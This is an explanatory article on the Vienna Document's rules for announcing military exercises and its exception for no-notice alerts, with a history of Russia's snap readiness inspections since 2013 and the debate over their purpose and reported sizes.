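# Russian snap exercises and the no-notice exception to advance notification of military activities

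## How European states agreed to announce their military exercises

The Vienna Document is a set of rules on military openness among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, the United States, Canada and nearly all of Europe. Its central rule is that a state planning a large exercise must tell all the others in writing at least 42 days before it starts. Above a certain size, the state must also invite them to observe. The rule has an exception for activities that begin without warning to the troops taking part, and Russia has held large exercises of this kind since 2013.

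The states adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and the latest edition in 2011. Diplomats call its provisions confidence- and security-building measures. These are agreed steps, such as advance notice, observation or inspection, that let states check that military activity is not preparation for attack.

### Why an exercise can alarm the neighbours

An army training for war does much of what it would do to start one. Brigades leave their barracks with fuel and ammunition, trains carry tanks across the country, and headquarters move into the field. A foreign general staff can see these movements by satellite but has to guess their purpose. It may mobilise in response to an exercise, or it may mistake an attack for an exercise and lose the days in which it could have prepared.

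In *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe* (2015), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Ian Anthony lists a reduced risk of false alarm among the main achievements of the European rules. Negotiators also worried about real attacks. Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel and former military adviser in Germany's mission to the OSCE, recalls in the OSCE's magazine *Security Community* the fear that a state could use recurrent large exercises to launch a surprise attack or prepare a big offensive at short notice. An exercise can also frighten a neighbour without an invasion. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large manoeuvres near the Polish border, which Richard Darilek, in *East–West Confidence-Building*, describes as an obvious attempt to intimidate Poles who wanted reform.

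Advance notice helps most in preventing false alarms. Neighbouring states learn the dates, place and size of an exercise before troops start moving, and can compare what they later see with the notice. In Darilek's account of the theory, more openness reduces suspicion, which leads to fewer miscalculations and makes war less likely.

Critics pointed out early on that an announced exercise, even one with invited foreign observers, might be a prelude to a surprise attack, and that a neighbour reassured by the notice could end up worse off than one that had stayed wary. Notice alone could not solve this problem, so negotiators later added compulsory observation and inspection. Darilek argues that these measures put an attacker in a "double bind". It can comply and risk that compliance slows its preparations or that outsiders detect them, or it can shut the outsiders out and lose surprise, because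 the refusal is itself a warning. Analysts disagreed about how much this would constrain an attacker in practice. Some in the 1980s thought a determined attacker could prepare within the notice rules, sit through several inspections and still strike unexpectedly, while others thought the chance of detection was too high for anyone to try.

Even states with satellites and spies can benefit from being told about exercises. Darilek concedes that neighbours would have found out about most exercises anyway, but thinks the habit of passing information by agreement may matter more than the details of that information. Once states routinely announce their large exercises, a large unannounced movement also stands out.

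### From Helsinki to Vienna

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975, thirty-five states first promised to announce large military manoeuvres in advance. The act came out of the conference that later grew into the OSCE, known until 1995 as the CSCE. Neither superpower much wanted the promise, but neutral and non-aligned states, which were left out of the parallel talks between the two alliances on cutting forces, insisted on something concrete about security. States were to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. They could choose whether to invite observers, and no state had a right to inspect. The Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

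The results were modest. By Richter's count, states gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions. States also gave notice of 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19 of them.

A follow-up meeting in Madrid, which ended in 1983, set stricter requirements for the next round. The new measures had to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and had to cover all of Europe as far as the Ural Mountains. According to the history published with the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, the talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and the delegates spent the first eighteen months debating their purpose. The Soviet side preferred declarations, while NATO wanted concrete obligations, including 45 days'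 notice. Agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow signalled that it would accept inspections on Soviet territory. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September, the day of their deadline, and finished three days later.

The Stockholm Document doubled the required notice to 42 days and roughly halved the size that triggered it, to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. States had to accept inspections and invite observers to exercises of at least 17,000 troops. They also had to exchange yearly calendars of their exercises and give even longer notice of the largest ones.

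The Vienna Documents lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks and the threshold for observers to 13,000 troops, and for the first time capped how many large exercises a state could hold. Further editions followed in 1994 and 1999. According to an article on the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, the states were then deadlocked for eleven years before they agreed on the version that entered into force on 1 December 2011.

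### What a state must announce

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) sets out the detailed duties, and Anthony's summary of the 2011 edition gives the same thresholds for notice and observation. A notifiable activity is one large enough that a state must tell the others about it. Land force activities are notifiable if they reach any one of four thresholds. "Artillery" here means guns, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm calibre and above.

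| Duty or limit | Troops | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written notice 42 days ahead | 9,000 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Invitation to observers | 13,000 | 300 | 500 | 250 |
| No more than six a year, and three at once | over 13,000 | over 300 | over 500 | over 300 |
| No more than three of those six | over 25,000 | over 400 | over 800 | over 400 |
| No more than one in three years | over 40,000 | over 900 | over 2,000 | over 900 |

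The observation threshold is higher than the notice threshold only for troops and tanks. An exercise with 500 armoured vehicles is open to observers regardless of how many troops take part. Landings from the sea, by helicopter or by parachute have lower thresholds of 3,000 troops for notice and 3,500 for observers.

The last three rows of the table give the ceilings, which limit how many large activities a state may hold. A state planning an exercise with more than 40,000 troops must also tell the others by 15 November of the second year before the exercise, then list it again in the next annual calendar. For an exercise in 2014, the state had to tell the others by 15 November 2012 and include it in the calendar a year later.

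Troops count towards these numbers only if they take part in "the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command", in the field, and form a division or at least two brigades or regiments. Support troops are included, but sailors and aircrews are not. The notice must still cover the air forces' part if the plan includes 200 or more sorties by aircraft other than helicopters. Two exercises of 8,000 soldiers each, held in the same week under separate commands, need no notice, while the same 16,000 under one headquarters need both notice and observers. The OSCE's 1999 text does not define a single operational command any further, and the state holding the exercise is the first to decide how to describe it.

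A state must also give notice when it moves land forces of the same size from one part of the area to another in order to concentrate them, whether or not they then train. The state whose territory hosts the activity must give the notice, even if none of its own soldiers take part.

These rules apply within the zone of application, which covers all of Europe with its adjoining seas and airspace. In Russia, the zone ends at the Urals. The five Central Asian states, Armenia and Azerbaijan added their territory by letters of January 1992. An exercise in Siberia or Texas is therefore outside the rules, but troops who come to Europe from either place are subject to them on arrival if there are enough of them. At sea and in the air, the rules cover only activities that affect security in Europe and form part of a notifiable activity there.

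### Inspection, consultation and the force of the promise

A state that doubts the information it has received can send inspectors. It names an area where it believes a notifiable activity is under way, and the receiving state must answer within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. The host may keep them out of sensitive sites, but it may not bar them from an exercise area by declaring it restricted. All the other states receive the inspectors' report within 14 days.

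No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, so a host has to allow at most six days of inspection a year, whatever the size of its territory. Darilek thought three inspections might already be too few under the Stockholm Document to prevent a misunderstanding, let alone a surprise attack.

The Vienna Document has a separate procedure for "unusual and unscheduled" military activities. These are significant movements of forces outside their normal peacetime locations that worry another state, with no minimum number of troops. The worried state asks for an explanation, and the other has 48 hours to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the first state, the two meet within another 48 hours. Either can then call a meeting of all OSCE states, again within 48 hours, which may recommend ways to halt the activity but cannot order a halt. The three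 steps can take up to six days, not counting the time governments spend deciding what to do next.

The document's final provisions describe the measures as "politically binding". Governments are obliged to one another to carry them out, but the document is not a treaty and no court can enforce it. The commitment is still firmer than the one made at Helsinki, which left states a good deal of discretion over what they reported. When a state falls short, the others can demand clarification or raise the matter at the yearly meeting on implementation. The OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre circulates the facts that states report, but under the OSCE's 1999 text it draws no conclusions from them, and in practice each government judges the others for itself. Anthony still found that compliance had been high, and took this as a sign of how seriously states had treated the system.

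### A planned exercise of 15,000 troops

Suppose a state plans an ordinary autumn exercise for 14 to 25 September. Three brigades, with 15,000 soldiers and 200 tanks in total, will train under one headquarters, and everyone involved knows the dates.

Ten months earlier, by 15 November of the previous year, the state lists the exercise in its annual calendar, giving the purpose, area, dates, number of troops and level of command. An exercise of this size counts as one of the six that the ceilings allow for the year. If the plan changes, the state corrects the entry by the time it sends the formal notice. If it cancels the exercise, it tells the other states at once.

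The formal notice is due by 3 August, 42 days before the start. It goes to every capital over the OSCE's communications network and gives much more detail than the calendar entry. It names the units down to brigade level and lists the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, guns and helicopters. It also gives the exercise area and the dates and tactical purpose of each phase. Foreign military staffs can compare this with the list of brigades and their home bases that the same state provides every December, and work out which barracks should be empty in September.

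Because 15,000 troops is above the observation threshold of 13,000, the host state also invites the other 56 governments to send observers. If the brigades arrive in stages and the force passes 13,000 on 16 September, observation has to start by that date. Replies are therefore due 21 days earlier, on 26 August, with the observers' names, ranks, passport details and flights. A government that has not replied by then cannot send observers. Each government may send two, for a total of 112 if all 56 accept.

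The host meets the observers at an agreed place and takes them to the exercise area. It briefs them on the purpose and phases of the exercise, including any changes since the notice, and gives them a map at a scale of at least 1:250,000. They may bring their own binoculars and cameras. Officers brief them daily on the exercise's progress, and they visit units and talk with commanders and soldiers. The host can keep them away from restricted sites and is encouraged, but not required, to take them up in a helicopter. Their task is to confirm that the exercise is non-threatening and matches the notice. Any state that wants to see more can request an inspection, as long as the host has not reached its inspection quota for the year.

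On 23 September the first brigade goes home, and the force drops below 13,000 troops and stays there. The host's duty to let observers watch ends that day, two days before the exercise does. The observers discuss what they have seen with the host's officers, the host drives them back to the agreed departure point, and they fly home at their own governments' expense.

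## The exception for activities that begin without warning to the troops

If the general staff had ordered the same three brigades out of their barracks on 14 September without warning the troops, the state would have had to notify the other 56 governments only that day, as the soldiers set off, rather than on 3 August. It would have had to admit observers only if the force stayed out for more than three days.

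### The wording

Soldiers and diplomats use the term "alerts" for notifiable activities that begin without advance notice to the troops involved. Paragraph 41 of the OSCE's 1999 text, which the 2011 edition carried over, exempts alerts from the "requirement for prior notification to be made 42 days in advance". Under paragraph 41.1, the state instead gives notice "at the time the troops involved commence such activities".

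Under the exception, other governments receive the same full form as for a planned exercise, but only on the first day of the activity. The state must also explain how the alert relates to any other notifiable activity, which matters when an alert runs alongside a planned exercise. The later notice leaves other governments less time to assess the activity. If three brigades go out on 14 September, analysts notified that day must judge a force that is already moving, without the six weeks they would have had to ask questions after a notice on 3 August.

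The start of an alert is open to interpretation because only troops in the field count towards the thresholds. If brigades are alerted on Monday and spend two days in barracks drawing ammunition and loading lorries, a government can argue that nothing notifiable begins until they leave on Wednesday. The wording supports that argument, since the deadline depends on when the troops begin the notifiable activity, not on when they receive the order.

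Under paragraph 58, a state need not invite observers to an alert unless it lasts more than 72 hours. After that, the ordinary duty applies for as long as the force stays at or above the observation threshold. Under an annex, the state sends the invitation with the notice, and the other governments have three days to reply. The annex has no rule for an alert that the state expects to finish in two days and then extends. In that case, observers have a right to watch from the 73rd hour, but the state has no fixed date for inviting them, and the other governments may then need up to three days to answer.

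A separate clause applies much the same rules to reservists. A state that plans to fill out a skeleton unit with more than 2,000 troops for longer than 21 days must announce this in its yearly data or at least 42 days ahead. If it calls up the reservists without warning, it can wait until the call-up "has taken effect", which may be even later than the start of an exercise.

### An alert hour by hour

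The deadlines for inspection and consultation are the same for alerts as for planned exercises. The table applies them to an alert of 15,000 troops, on the assumption that a neighbour requests both an inspection and an explanation as soon as the notice arrives and does not delay at any later step. Each entry gives the latest time the rules allow.

| Hours after the troops set off | What must have happened |
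|---|---|
| 0 | The state sends its notice, with an invitation to observers if the alert will last more than 72 hours. The neighbour sends its two requests. |
| 24 | The state has answered the request for an inspection. |
| 36 | The state has let the inspectors into the country. |
| 48 | The state has explained the activity. |
| 72 | The other governments have replied to the invitation. From now on observers may watch, as long as the force numbers at least 13,000. |
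| 84, plus travel to the area | The inspectors have finished. |
| 96 | The two states have met. |
| 144 | All OSCE states have met. |

A three-day alert can end before any observer has a right to see it. Inspectors might not enter the country until the alert is half over, and they still have to reach the area. One inspection covers a single area no bigger than an army-level activity needs, so inspectors see only part of a very large alert. Inspecting an alert spread over three such areas would use up the host's inspection quota for the year and require requests from three different governments.

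These times leave out the hours that governments spend deciding. If the neighbour took a full day to decide, its inspectors might not cross the border until the 60th hour. Robert Barry, who led the American delegation at Stockholm, thought Washington could decide within a few hours. His written answers appear in *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986), the record of a congressional hearing by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, an American body that monitors how states keep their Helsinki promises. The commission's members asked how far Soviet troops could get in the 36 hours before an inspection began, and named Budapest and Warsaw. Barry replied that, judging by Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980–81, the Soviet Union would need well over 36 hours to prepare a major move against the people of an allied state. He expected inspection to help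 deter such a move, but not to prevent it. He was speaking of operations against whole countries, and a smaller one might need less preparation.

### Why the soldiers must not know, and who wanted the clause

A readiness test measures how quickly a brigade can leave its base after receiving an order. The result depends on how many soldiers are on the base, how many vehicles start, where the ammunition is and whether the commander can reach the staff outside working hours. A brigade with six weeks' warning can cancel leave, repair its tanks, borrow spare parts and rehearse the drive. It will then record a good time, but the general staff will not learn how quickly it could move without that preparation. An unannounced test avoids this problem.

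This argument is strongest for a defender. A defender has to start with its units in whatever condition they are in, on a day the attacker has chosen and can prepare for. NATO governments in the 1980s saw themselves as the defenders, and they asked for the exception. Two months after the deal, Barry, the chief American negotiator, gave the alert clause as an example when the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe asked him about loopholes in the Stockholm Document. He wrote that the West had sought the clause to allow the readiness training that protects against surprise attack. Barry was giving one side's account, and he did not say whether the Soviet delegation objected.

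The Helsinki Final Act already allowed a later deadline for manoeuvres arranged at short notice, which a state was to announce as early as possible before they began. The Stockholm exception is stricter in one respect, because short notice is no longer enough and the troops themselves must have had no warning. But it also lets the state wait until the activity starts before announcing it.

The exception fitted badly with NATO's aims for the talks. In *Building Confidence and Security in Europe*, a RAND study, Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues (1986) found three core aims in the public statements of the United States and the alliance: to make it harder to threaten force for political ends, to reduce misunderstanding and miscalculation, and to make surprise attack less likely. Alerts may make surprise attack less likely if they keep the defender's troops ready, but they work against the other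 two aims, because a sudden movement of troops is easy to misread and makes an effective threat.

In September 1981 the Soviet Union held Zapad-81, an exercise of 100,000 troops, without announcing it. When Washington protested, Moscow replied that the exercise lay outside the strip of Soviet territory that the Helsinki notice rule covered. The Stockholm Document removed that defence by widening the zone, but it also introduced the exception for alerts.

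The wording of the exception barely changed between the Stockholm Document and the 1999 Vienna Document. Paragraph 32 of the first and paragraph 41 of the second differ by one comma, and the sentences on the 72-hour threshold match. The states did change the procedure for observers. The Stockholm Document gave governments 21 days to answer any invitation, so a two-week alert could end before the replies were due. The 1999 document cut this to three days for alerts.

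### What the clause leaves open

The exception depends on whether the troops were warned in advance, which outsiders cannot easily check. The state does not have to prove that its troops were unwarned. It does not even have to say so, because the agreed notification form has no entry for this.

"The troops involved" is also imprecise. Some officers always know about an alert of 15,000 people in advance, because they have to plan it, find the trains and clear the training grounds. The text does not specify how far down the ranks this knowledge can spread before the troops count as warned, or what follows if one brigade in three gets a hint. A suspicious government can ask for clarification, and its inspectors can request briefings from commanders in the area, but officers of the host state accompany them throughout. The government would probably have to rely on its own intelligence services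 for evidence that units had been preparing for weeks.

The condition also covers only the beginning of the activity. By the second day every soldier knows about the exercise, and the general staff may have planned weeks of manoeuvres to follow. No clause makes a long alert subject to the ordinary notice requirements. Paragraph 41 also does not limit how often a state may use the exception or how many troops it may call out, so a government could hold an alert every month. Barry named two remedies for a breach of the Stockholm rules: inspection and the suspension of other states' obligations. Neither is much use against a government that constantly relies on the exception but complies with its wording.

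The exception is meant to keep only the troops from knowing in advance, but it also keeps every other government from knowing. This can be defended on practical grounds, since a notice sent to 56 capitals six weeks early would probably leak, and the brigades would read about the exercise in a newspaper. Telling a few neighbouring defence ministries the evening before would carry much less risk and still spare those neighbours the worst of the alarm, but the state would have to trust them with the secret. The Vienna Document neither requires such private notice nor provides a channel for it. It does encourage neighbours to agree on extra measures, and two governments could use that provision to promise each other a confidential warning.

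States can also announce more than they must. In February 2025, the Belarusian defence ministry voluntarily told the other states about a snap check of its forces, including its aims, timing and numbers, the state news agency BelTA reported in *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025). The check had begun on 3 February, the day before the report appeared, so even a voluntary notice can concern troops who are already on the move.

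### Early warnings

Darilek, who had published an analysis of the Stockholm measures in early 1987, later judged that they could be improved, above all to guard against intimidation. A state could still stage large exercises as alerts "with impunity during a crisis", he wrote, and these would tend to make escalation more likely. Intimidation differs from surprise attack because a government that wants to frighten a neighbour does not need secrecy once its tanks are on the road. Giving notice may even help it, since every capital then learns the size of the force.

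It is harder to know whether earlier notice would calm anyone in a crisis. In the spring of 1986, while the Stockholm talks were still going on, researchers at RAND ran two political-military games, in which players act for governments in an invented crisis. *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987) describes the results. The games set the United States against the Soviet Union, with various possible European measures in force. The researchers wanted to find out whether the measures help leaders make crucial distinctions and decisions, neither help nor harm, or can do more harm than good.

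The games produced no evidence that the measures could reduce the risk of miscalculation or misunderstanding. The measures did not appear to make misunderstandings worse either. The players tended to concentrate on their own beliefs and ignore evidence about the other side's intentions.

Two games are thin evidence, and they did not test the alert clause itself, because the players worked with possible measures months before the delegates agreed on the final text. The results still weaken one argument for closing the exception. If leaders in a crisis ignore what they learn about the other side, six more weeks of notice may not reassure them much. But notice is also useful before a crisis, when staff officers rather than ministers read it, and the games had little bearing on those uses. Kahan and colleagues called for more research on how intimidation and surprise interact, which matters for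 alerts in particular because a state can use an alert to intimidate or to surprise.

### Whether the ceilings cover alerts

A limit on the size or number of exercises could restrain alerts even where a notice rule does not. The United States opposed such limits at Stockholm, where the neutral and non-aligned states wanted to cap the size of exercises at a multiple of the notice threshold. The version that the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe put to the American side set the cap at five times the threshold, or about 50,000 troops, and limited exercises to 17 days. Washington replied that NATO held larger training exercises than anyone else at the talks, while those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, usually reached neither figure. The cap would therefore have restricted mainly the Western side.

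By 1989 NATO had come to support limits on exercises. Darilek reports that in the talks on conventional forces that opened that March, the alliance proposed that no party should hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops or 800 tanks more than once every two years. The Vienna Document sets similar limits, but they apply to activities "subject to prior notification", and it is disputable whether an alert is such an activity.

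A government that wants its alerts exempt from the ceilings can point to the wording. The ceilings refer to "prior notification", which means notice given beforehand, and a state announces an alert only as it begins. The drafters could have used the broader term "notifiable", as they did in the clauses on alerts. A footnote defines it as "subject to notification", without the word "prior".

There is also a practical argument for exemption. Paragraph 70, which requires the early announcement of activities above 40,000 troops, uses the narrower phrase too. If the paragraph covered alerts, no state could hold a surprise test of that size. The Stockholm Document had already used the same phrase in similar requirements for exercises above 40,000 and 75,000 troops. It seems unlikely that the NATO governments, having just obtained an exception for readiness training, meant to give it up for their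 largest forces.

On the opposing view, "subject to prior notification" names a class of activities. A footnote in the Stockholm text explains the phrase by referring to the whole chapter on prior notification, which covers activities based on their kind and size. An alert of 15,000 troops in the field under one command meets those criteria. The exception would then exempt the state only from the 42-day notice period, and the alert would still count towards the ceilings like any other exercise.

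The ceilings also make more sense under this reading. If alerts do not count, a state that has already held its one exercise above 40,000 troops in three years can hold another next month, provided it does not warn the troops. The ceilings would then bind only states that give their troops warning. Before the Stockholm talks ended, American officials told the commission in written answers that a yearly forecast of exercises could have "a constraining effect on unscheduled military activities", and that they were looking for ways to strengthen it.

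A sensible compromise would be to count alerts towards the yearly totals after they take place, without requiring states to announce them two years ahead. States could still hold surprise tests, but not an unlimited number of large ones. The text gives little support for this, because the limits on numbers and the duty of early announcement use the same phrase, so an alert is either subject to both or exempt from both.

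The wording better supports the reading that alerts are exempt from the ceilings. The largest activities must be announced up to two years ahead, so the drafters are unlikely to have meant to include alerts. A government can therefore avoid the ceilings by not telling its soldiers about an activity in advance. Under paragraph 71, activities outside the annual calendar "should be as few as possible", but this too covers only activities subject to prior notification. No one can rule on the question, so a government that plans an alert of 100,000 troops decides for itself whether the ceilings apply, and other governments can only object.

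## Russia's surprise readiness inspections since 2013

In February 2013 Russia began a series of large alerts to test its forces. The Warsaw-based analyst Andrzej Wilk writes in *Russian army justifies its reforms* (2013) that the Soviet army last held tests on that scale in the 1980s. Russian officials said they were checking whether the reformed army worked, while neighbouring countries suspected the alerts were threats or practice for an invasion. Frank Pandolfe, an American vice admiral, told Congress in April 2014 that the drills served both to sharpen readiness and to create "strategic uncertainty" about whether the troops would go on to attack (testimony reproduced in *Russia's Regional Power*, on the blog Russian Defense Policy).

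### What a snap inspection is

In a snap inspection, the General Staff puts units on alert without warning, usually moves them to a training ground far from their bases, and has them manoeuvre and fire there. Many writers call this a snap exercise.

Ordinary Russian training follows a timetable. According to Wilk, staffs plan firing-range exercises at least a year ahead, when they divide up the budget, and spend the last two or three months on direct preparation. Each training year ends with a strategic exercise that rotates among the military districts, the regional commands of the Russian forces. It is called Zapad in the west, Vostok in the east, Tsentr in the centre and Kavkaz in the south. Participating units know the season and place long in advance.

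A mobilisation brings units up to wartime strength with reservists and takes stored equipment out of depots, whereas most of the people in an inspection are already serving. An inspection may include a little mobilisation practice. In September 2014 the Defence Ministry called up 6,500 reservists in the Far East and took about 450 weapons and vehicles out of storage, as Interfax reported in *Large-scale combat-readiness inspection highlights number of unresolved issues* (2014).

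A deployment for war uses the same trains, aircraft and roads as an inspection. The troops have different orders and do not go home after a week, but a neighbouring state cannot see either difference when the first trains leave.

### From the alarm to the journey home

The February 2013 inspection set the pattern for later ones. The General Staff planned it on the defence minister's order. At 04:00 on 18 February, duty officers received packets ordering them to raise their units' readiness and carry out training missions. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, later described what followed, and Russian Defense Policy summarises his account.

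The first problems came when the alarm was raised. Duty officers were unsure how to receive the order and handled the automated command system badly. The Airborne Troops and the Russian base in Tajikistan took too long to alert their units. The base commander blamed old local telephone lines.

Next, the units had to leave their bases with whatever equipment worked. According to Wilk, four helicopters and two self-propelled guns failed to start, and two of the paratroopers' fighting vehicles broke down on the road.

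Paratroopers from Ivanovo, north-east of Moscow, then flew in twenty heavy transport aircraft to an airfield near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals. From there the force, probably a reinforced battalion, marched 100 kilometres through deep snow, at minus 20 degrees, to an unfamiliar training ground.

Later inspections moved far more people. In July 2013, thirty transport aircraft carried 8,500 personnel in 167 flights, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Russian Eastern Command exercises completed*. One infantry brigade arrived by sea, and the trains covered 1,000 kilometres a day, compared with a norm of 600. In September 2014, two battalion groups from the west of the country travelled to Khabarovsk and Sakhalin and collected their vehicles and weapons there, which is much faster than bringing tanks across Russia with them.

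In the live phase the troops manoeuvre and fire, often against other units that play the enemy. In July 2013 an army from the Central district played the enemy. The unfamiliar ground matters because Russian tank crews normally practised on a home range. Viktor Litovkin, the editor of a Russian military weekly, wrote that the crews knew that range down to the last knoll and fired from a few training tanks, and that they were lost when they had to use their own tanks on unfamiliar terrain.

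After an inspection, the troops go home and the General Staff reports on it. In February 2013 Gerasimov delivered the report in front of journalists, and this openness surprised Litovkin.

Some of these inspections were not complete surprises. Gerasimov said that the February inspection caught everyone unprepared, but Russian media reported that units had up to two weeks to prepare for the Black Sea exercise at the end of March. Critics called the unannounced tests a fiction. Wilk thinks this goes too far, because units had previously known about such drills months ahead. If the reports were right, the March exercise would not have qualified for the no-notice exception, but it did not need the exception because its published size of about 7,100 soldiers was below the advance notification threshold of 9,000.

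### The inspections on record

Wilk lists eight large inspections between February and May 2013. The table below includes four of them and omits those that tested only a single missile or airborne division, or only the Northern Fleet. Most of the dates for 2014 and 2015 come from *NATO-Russia Exercise Gap* (2015), a chart published by the US Senate Armed Services Committee. The dates for 2016 come from The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Begins Surprise Inspections for 'Combat Readiness'* (2016) and from reports by Interfax (2016). Troop numbers come directly from Russian announcements, except those marked with an asterisk, which come from an outside publication. A dash means that these sources give no number.

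| Dates | Days | Forces | Troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 February 2013 | 4 | Central district, parts of Southern, paratroopers | 7,000 |
| 12–17 March 2013 | 6 | Eastern district, Pacific Fleet | – |
| 28–31 March 2013 | 4 | Black Sea Fleet, Southern district, paratroopers | at least 7,100* |
| 27–30 May 2013 | 4 | Air and air defence forces, Western district | 8,700* |
| 13–20 July 2013 | 8 | Eastern and Central districts, Pacific Fleet | up to 160,000 |
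| 26 February–3 March 2014 | 6 | Western and Central districts | about 150,000* |
| 21–28 June 2014 | 8 | Central district | – |
| September 2014 | – | Eastern and Central districts, paratroopers | – |
| 5–10 December 2014 | 6 | Kaliningrad | 9,000* |
| 16–21 March 2015 | 6 | Northern Fleet, Western district | over 38,000* |
| From 8 February 2016 | – | Southern district, parts of Central | 8,500 |
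| 14–22 June 2016 | 9 | Units across the country | – |
| 25–31 August 2016 | 7 | Southern district, parts of Western and Central | – |
| July 2020 | – | Southern and Western districts, marines, paratroopers | – |
| From 25 January 2022 | – | Southern district | over 6,000 |

The asterisked figures for 2013 come from Wilk, those for February 2014 from NATO, those for December 2014 from Hurt in *Swedish Security and Defence in 2014 as Seen from the East*, and those for March 2015 from the Senate committee. None of these sources describes an independent count, so these figures may well come from Russia too.

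The list is far from complete. Gerasimov told senior officers that by November 2017 Russian forces had held 24 snap exercises as large as the annual strategic exercises, along with many smaller ones. Anthony counts six large snap exercises in 2013 and five in 2014. His total for 2013 is lower than Wilk's for that spring alone, so the two must define "large" differently.

If the announced figures were honest, Russia needed the no-notice exception less often than its reputation suggests. The July 2013 inspection took place thousands of kilometres east of the Urals, outside the zone of application. Several inspections inside the zone had announced totals a little under the notification threshold of 9,000 troops. The Kaliningrad inspection of December 2014 involved 9,000 people and 55 warships, but sailors do not count towards the threshold. In the two clear cases, February 2014 and March 2015,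 the announced numbers would have required six weeks' notice if the troops had been warned.

### How far to trust the numbers

The most famous total is the 160,000 of July 2013. On 13 July the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that the exercise had involved up to 81,000 people the evening before and up to 160,000 that morning. The figures for tanks, aircraft and warships did not change, as RIA Novosti noted in *Russia's Snap Military Drills Expand* (2013). The Russian columnist Alexander Golts, in *Some Military Dreams Never Come True* (2013), classed the number as a miracle because it was almost a quarter of the armed forces.

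Russian Defense Policy's explanation is probably right. The Eastern district had roughly 160,000 troops in all, and the ministry seems to have counted everyone the exercise affected. Foreign reports that Russia had "mobilised" or "deployed" 160,000 soldiers were wrong, because most of them already served in the region. The exercise was still very large. *The Russian army* (2013), from OSW, the institute where Wilk works, lists five land armies and 17 training grounds.

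In *Zapad 2021 and Russia's Potential for Warfighting* (Norberg and Simpson, 2021), Johan Norberg of the Swedish Defence Research Agency and Natalie Simpson warn that the Russian Defence Ministry's data are often vague and nearly impossible to check. They add that Russia may want to intimidate by looking stronger than it is. *Rehearsals for war*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the ministry has the opposite motive in European Russia, where higher figures bring a duty to give notice and admit observers.

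The figures for scheduled exercises fit this pattern. Russia announced 11,920 troops for Zapad 2013, held in the west, while NATO estimated 90,000. For Tsentr 2011, in the Central district, both figures were 12,000. Russian totals for snap inspections are therefore more likely to be too high in the Far East and too low in the west. NATO publishes no comparable pairs of figures for the snap inspections, so the size of any error is unknown.

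### After the invasion of 2022

Large inspections continued after 2017. The CSTO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of the Russian-led military alliance, reported that Putin ordered one in July 2020 that covered both western districts along with marines and paratroopers. On 25 January 2022 the Southern district went on alert again and sent over 6,000 troops to its training grounds, according to TASS's *Combat readiness inspection kicks off in Russia’s south*.

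A month later Russia invaded Ukraine, and many of the units that the inspections used to call out went to fight. That alone would explain a change in the inspections, because a general staff has little reason to test how quickly a brigade can leave its barracks when it is already at the front, and few spare troops for a large alert near the western border. But the inspections did not stop altogether. In April 2023 the Defence Ministry put the Pacific Fleet on alert for an inspection on the far side of the country from the war.

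### The case that these were real tests

Anthony reports that Russian authorities presented the inspections as a necessary check on the results of the reforms that followed the August 2008 war against Georgia. Russia won that war in five days, but its units were so undermanned that, according to NATO, commanders had to attack with a hastily assembled force. The reforms were meant to produce a smaller army that could react much faster.

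The inspections found faults. In February 2013 Gerasimov admitted that nearly two-thirds of the aircraft, apparently those of the units being inspected, were in disrepair. In one Central district brigade the drivers were badly trained, most tank crews shot no better than "satisfactory", and officers fresh from military school knew little about their own weapons. In another formation a hundred radios did not work.

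In response, the ministry lengthened recruits' basic training by a month, to four months. It also found that units had been drawing money for fuel and ammunition as if they were at full strength, and told them that funds for future exercises would match their actual number of soldiers. Gerasimov cited the breakdowns to support Shoigu's decision to bring back army repair units, which an earlier minister had replaced with contractors.

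After the July inspection, Shoigu complained that the army still shot poorly. Crews had an allowance of 20 rounds, and he wanted at least five times as many. Crews abroad fired 160 a year. The vehicles did better, with 3 to 4 per cent breaking down, which PONARS Eurasia calls a clear improvement on a decade earlier. A Russian commentary on Johnson's Russia List, *Russian army responds to problems seen in drills*, attributes the July success to the lessons of February.

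Advance warning also explains part of the improvement. After February the ministry announced that more inspections would come, which, Wilk points out, gave every commander time to check the equipment and prepare just in case. Such preparation made the army more ready, so the tests may have worked partly because commanders expected them. Other faults recurred. In September 2014 the authorities on Sakhalin failed to call up enough reservists, and the ministry had to make up the shortfall from other regions. Shoigu said that some officials had not learned from the previous year's Zapad exercise.

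Wilk accepts that the tests were real but doubts that their main purpose was to find faults. He reads them chiefly as domestic politics. The previous defence minister had lost his post in a corruption scandal in November 2012, the economy was slowing, and the army wanted to keep its budget for new weapons. The fairly good results were evidence that the reforms had worked, and the broken helicopters were evidence that the army needed more money and that industry was to blame. No senior commanders were dismissed, which suggests to Wilk that nobody at the top was badly disappointed.

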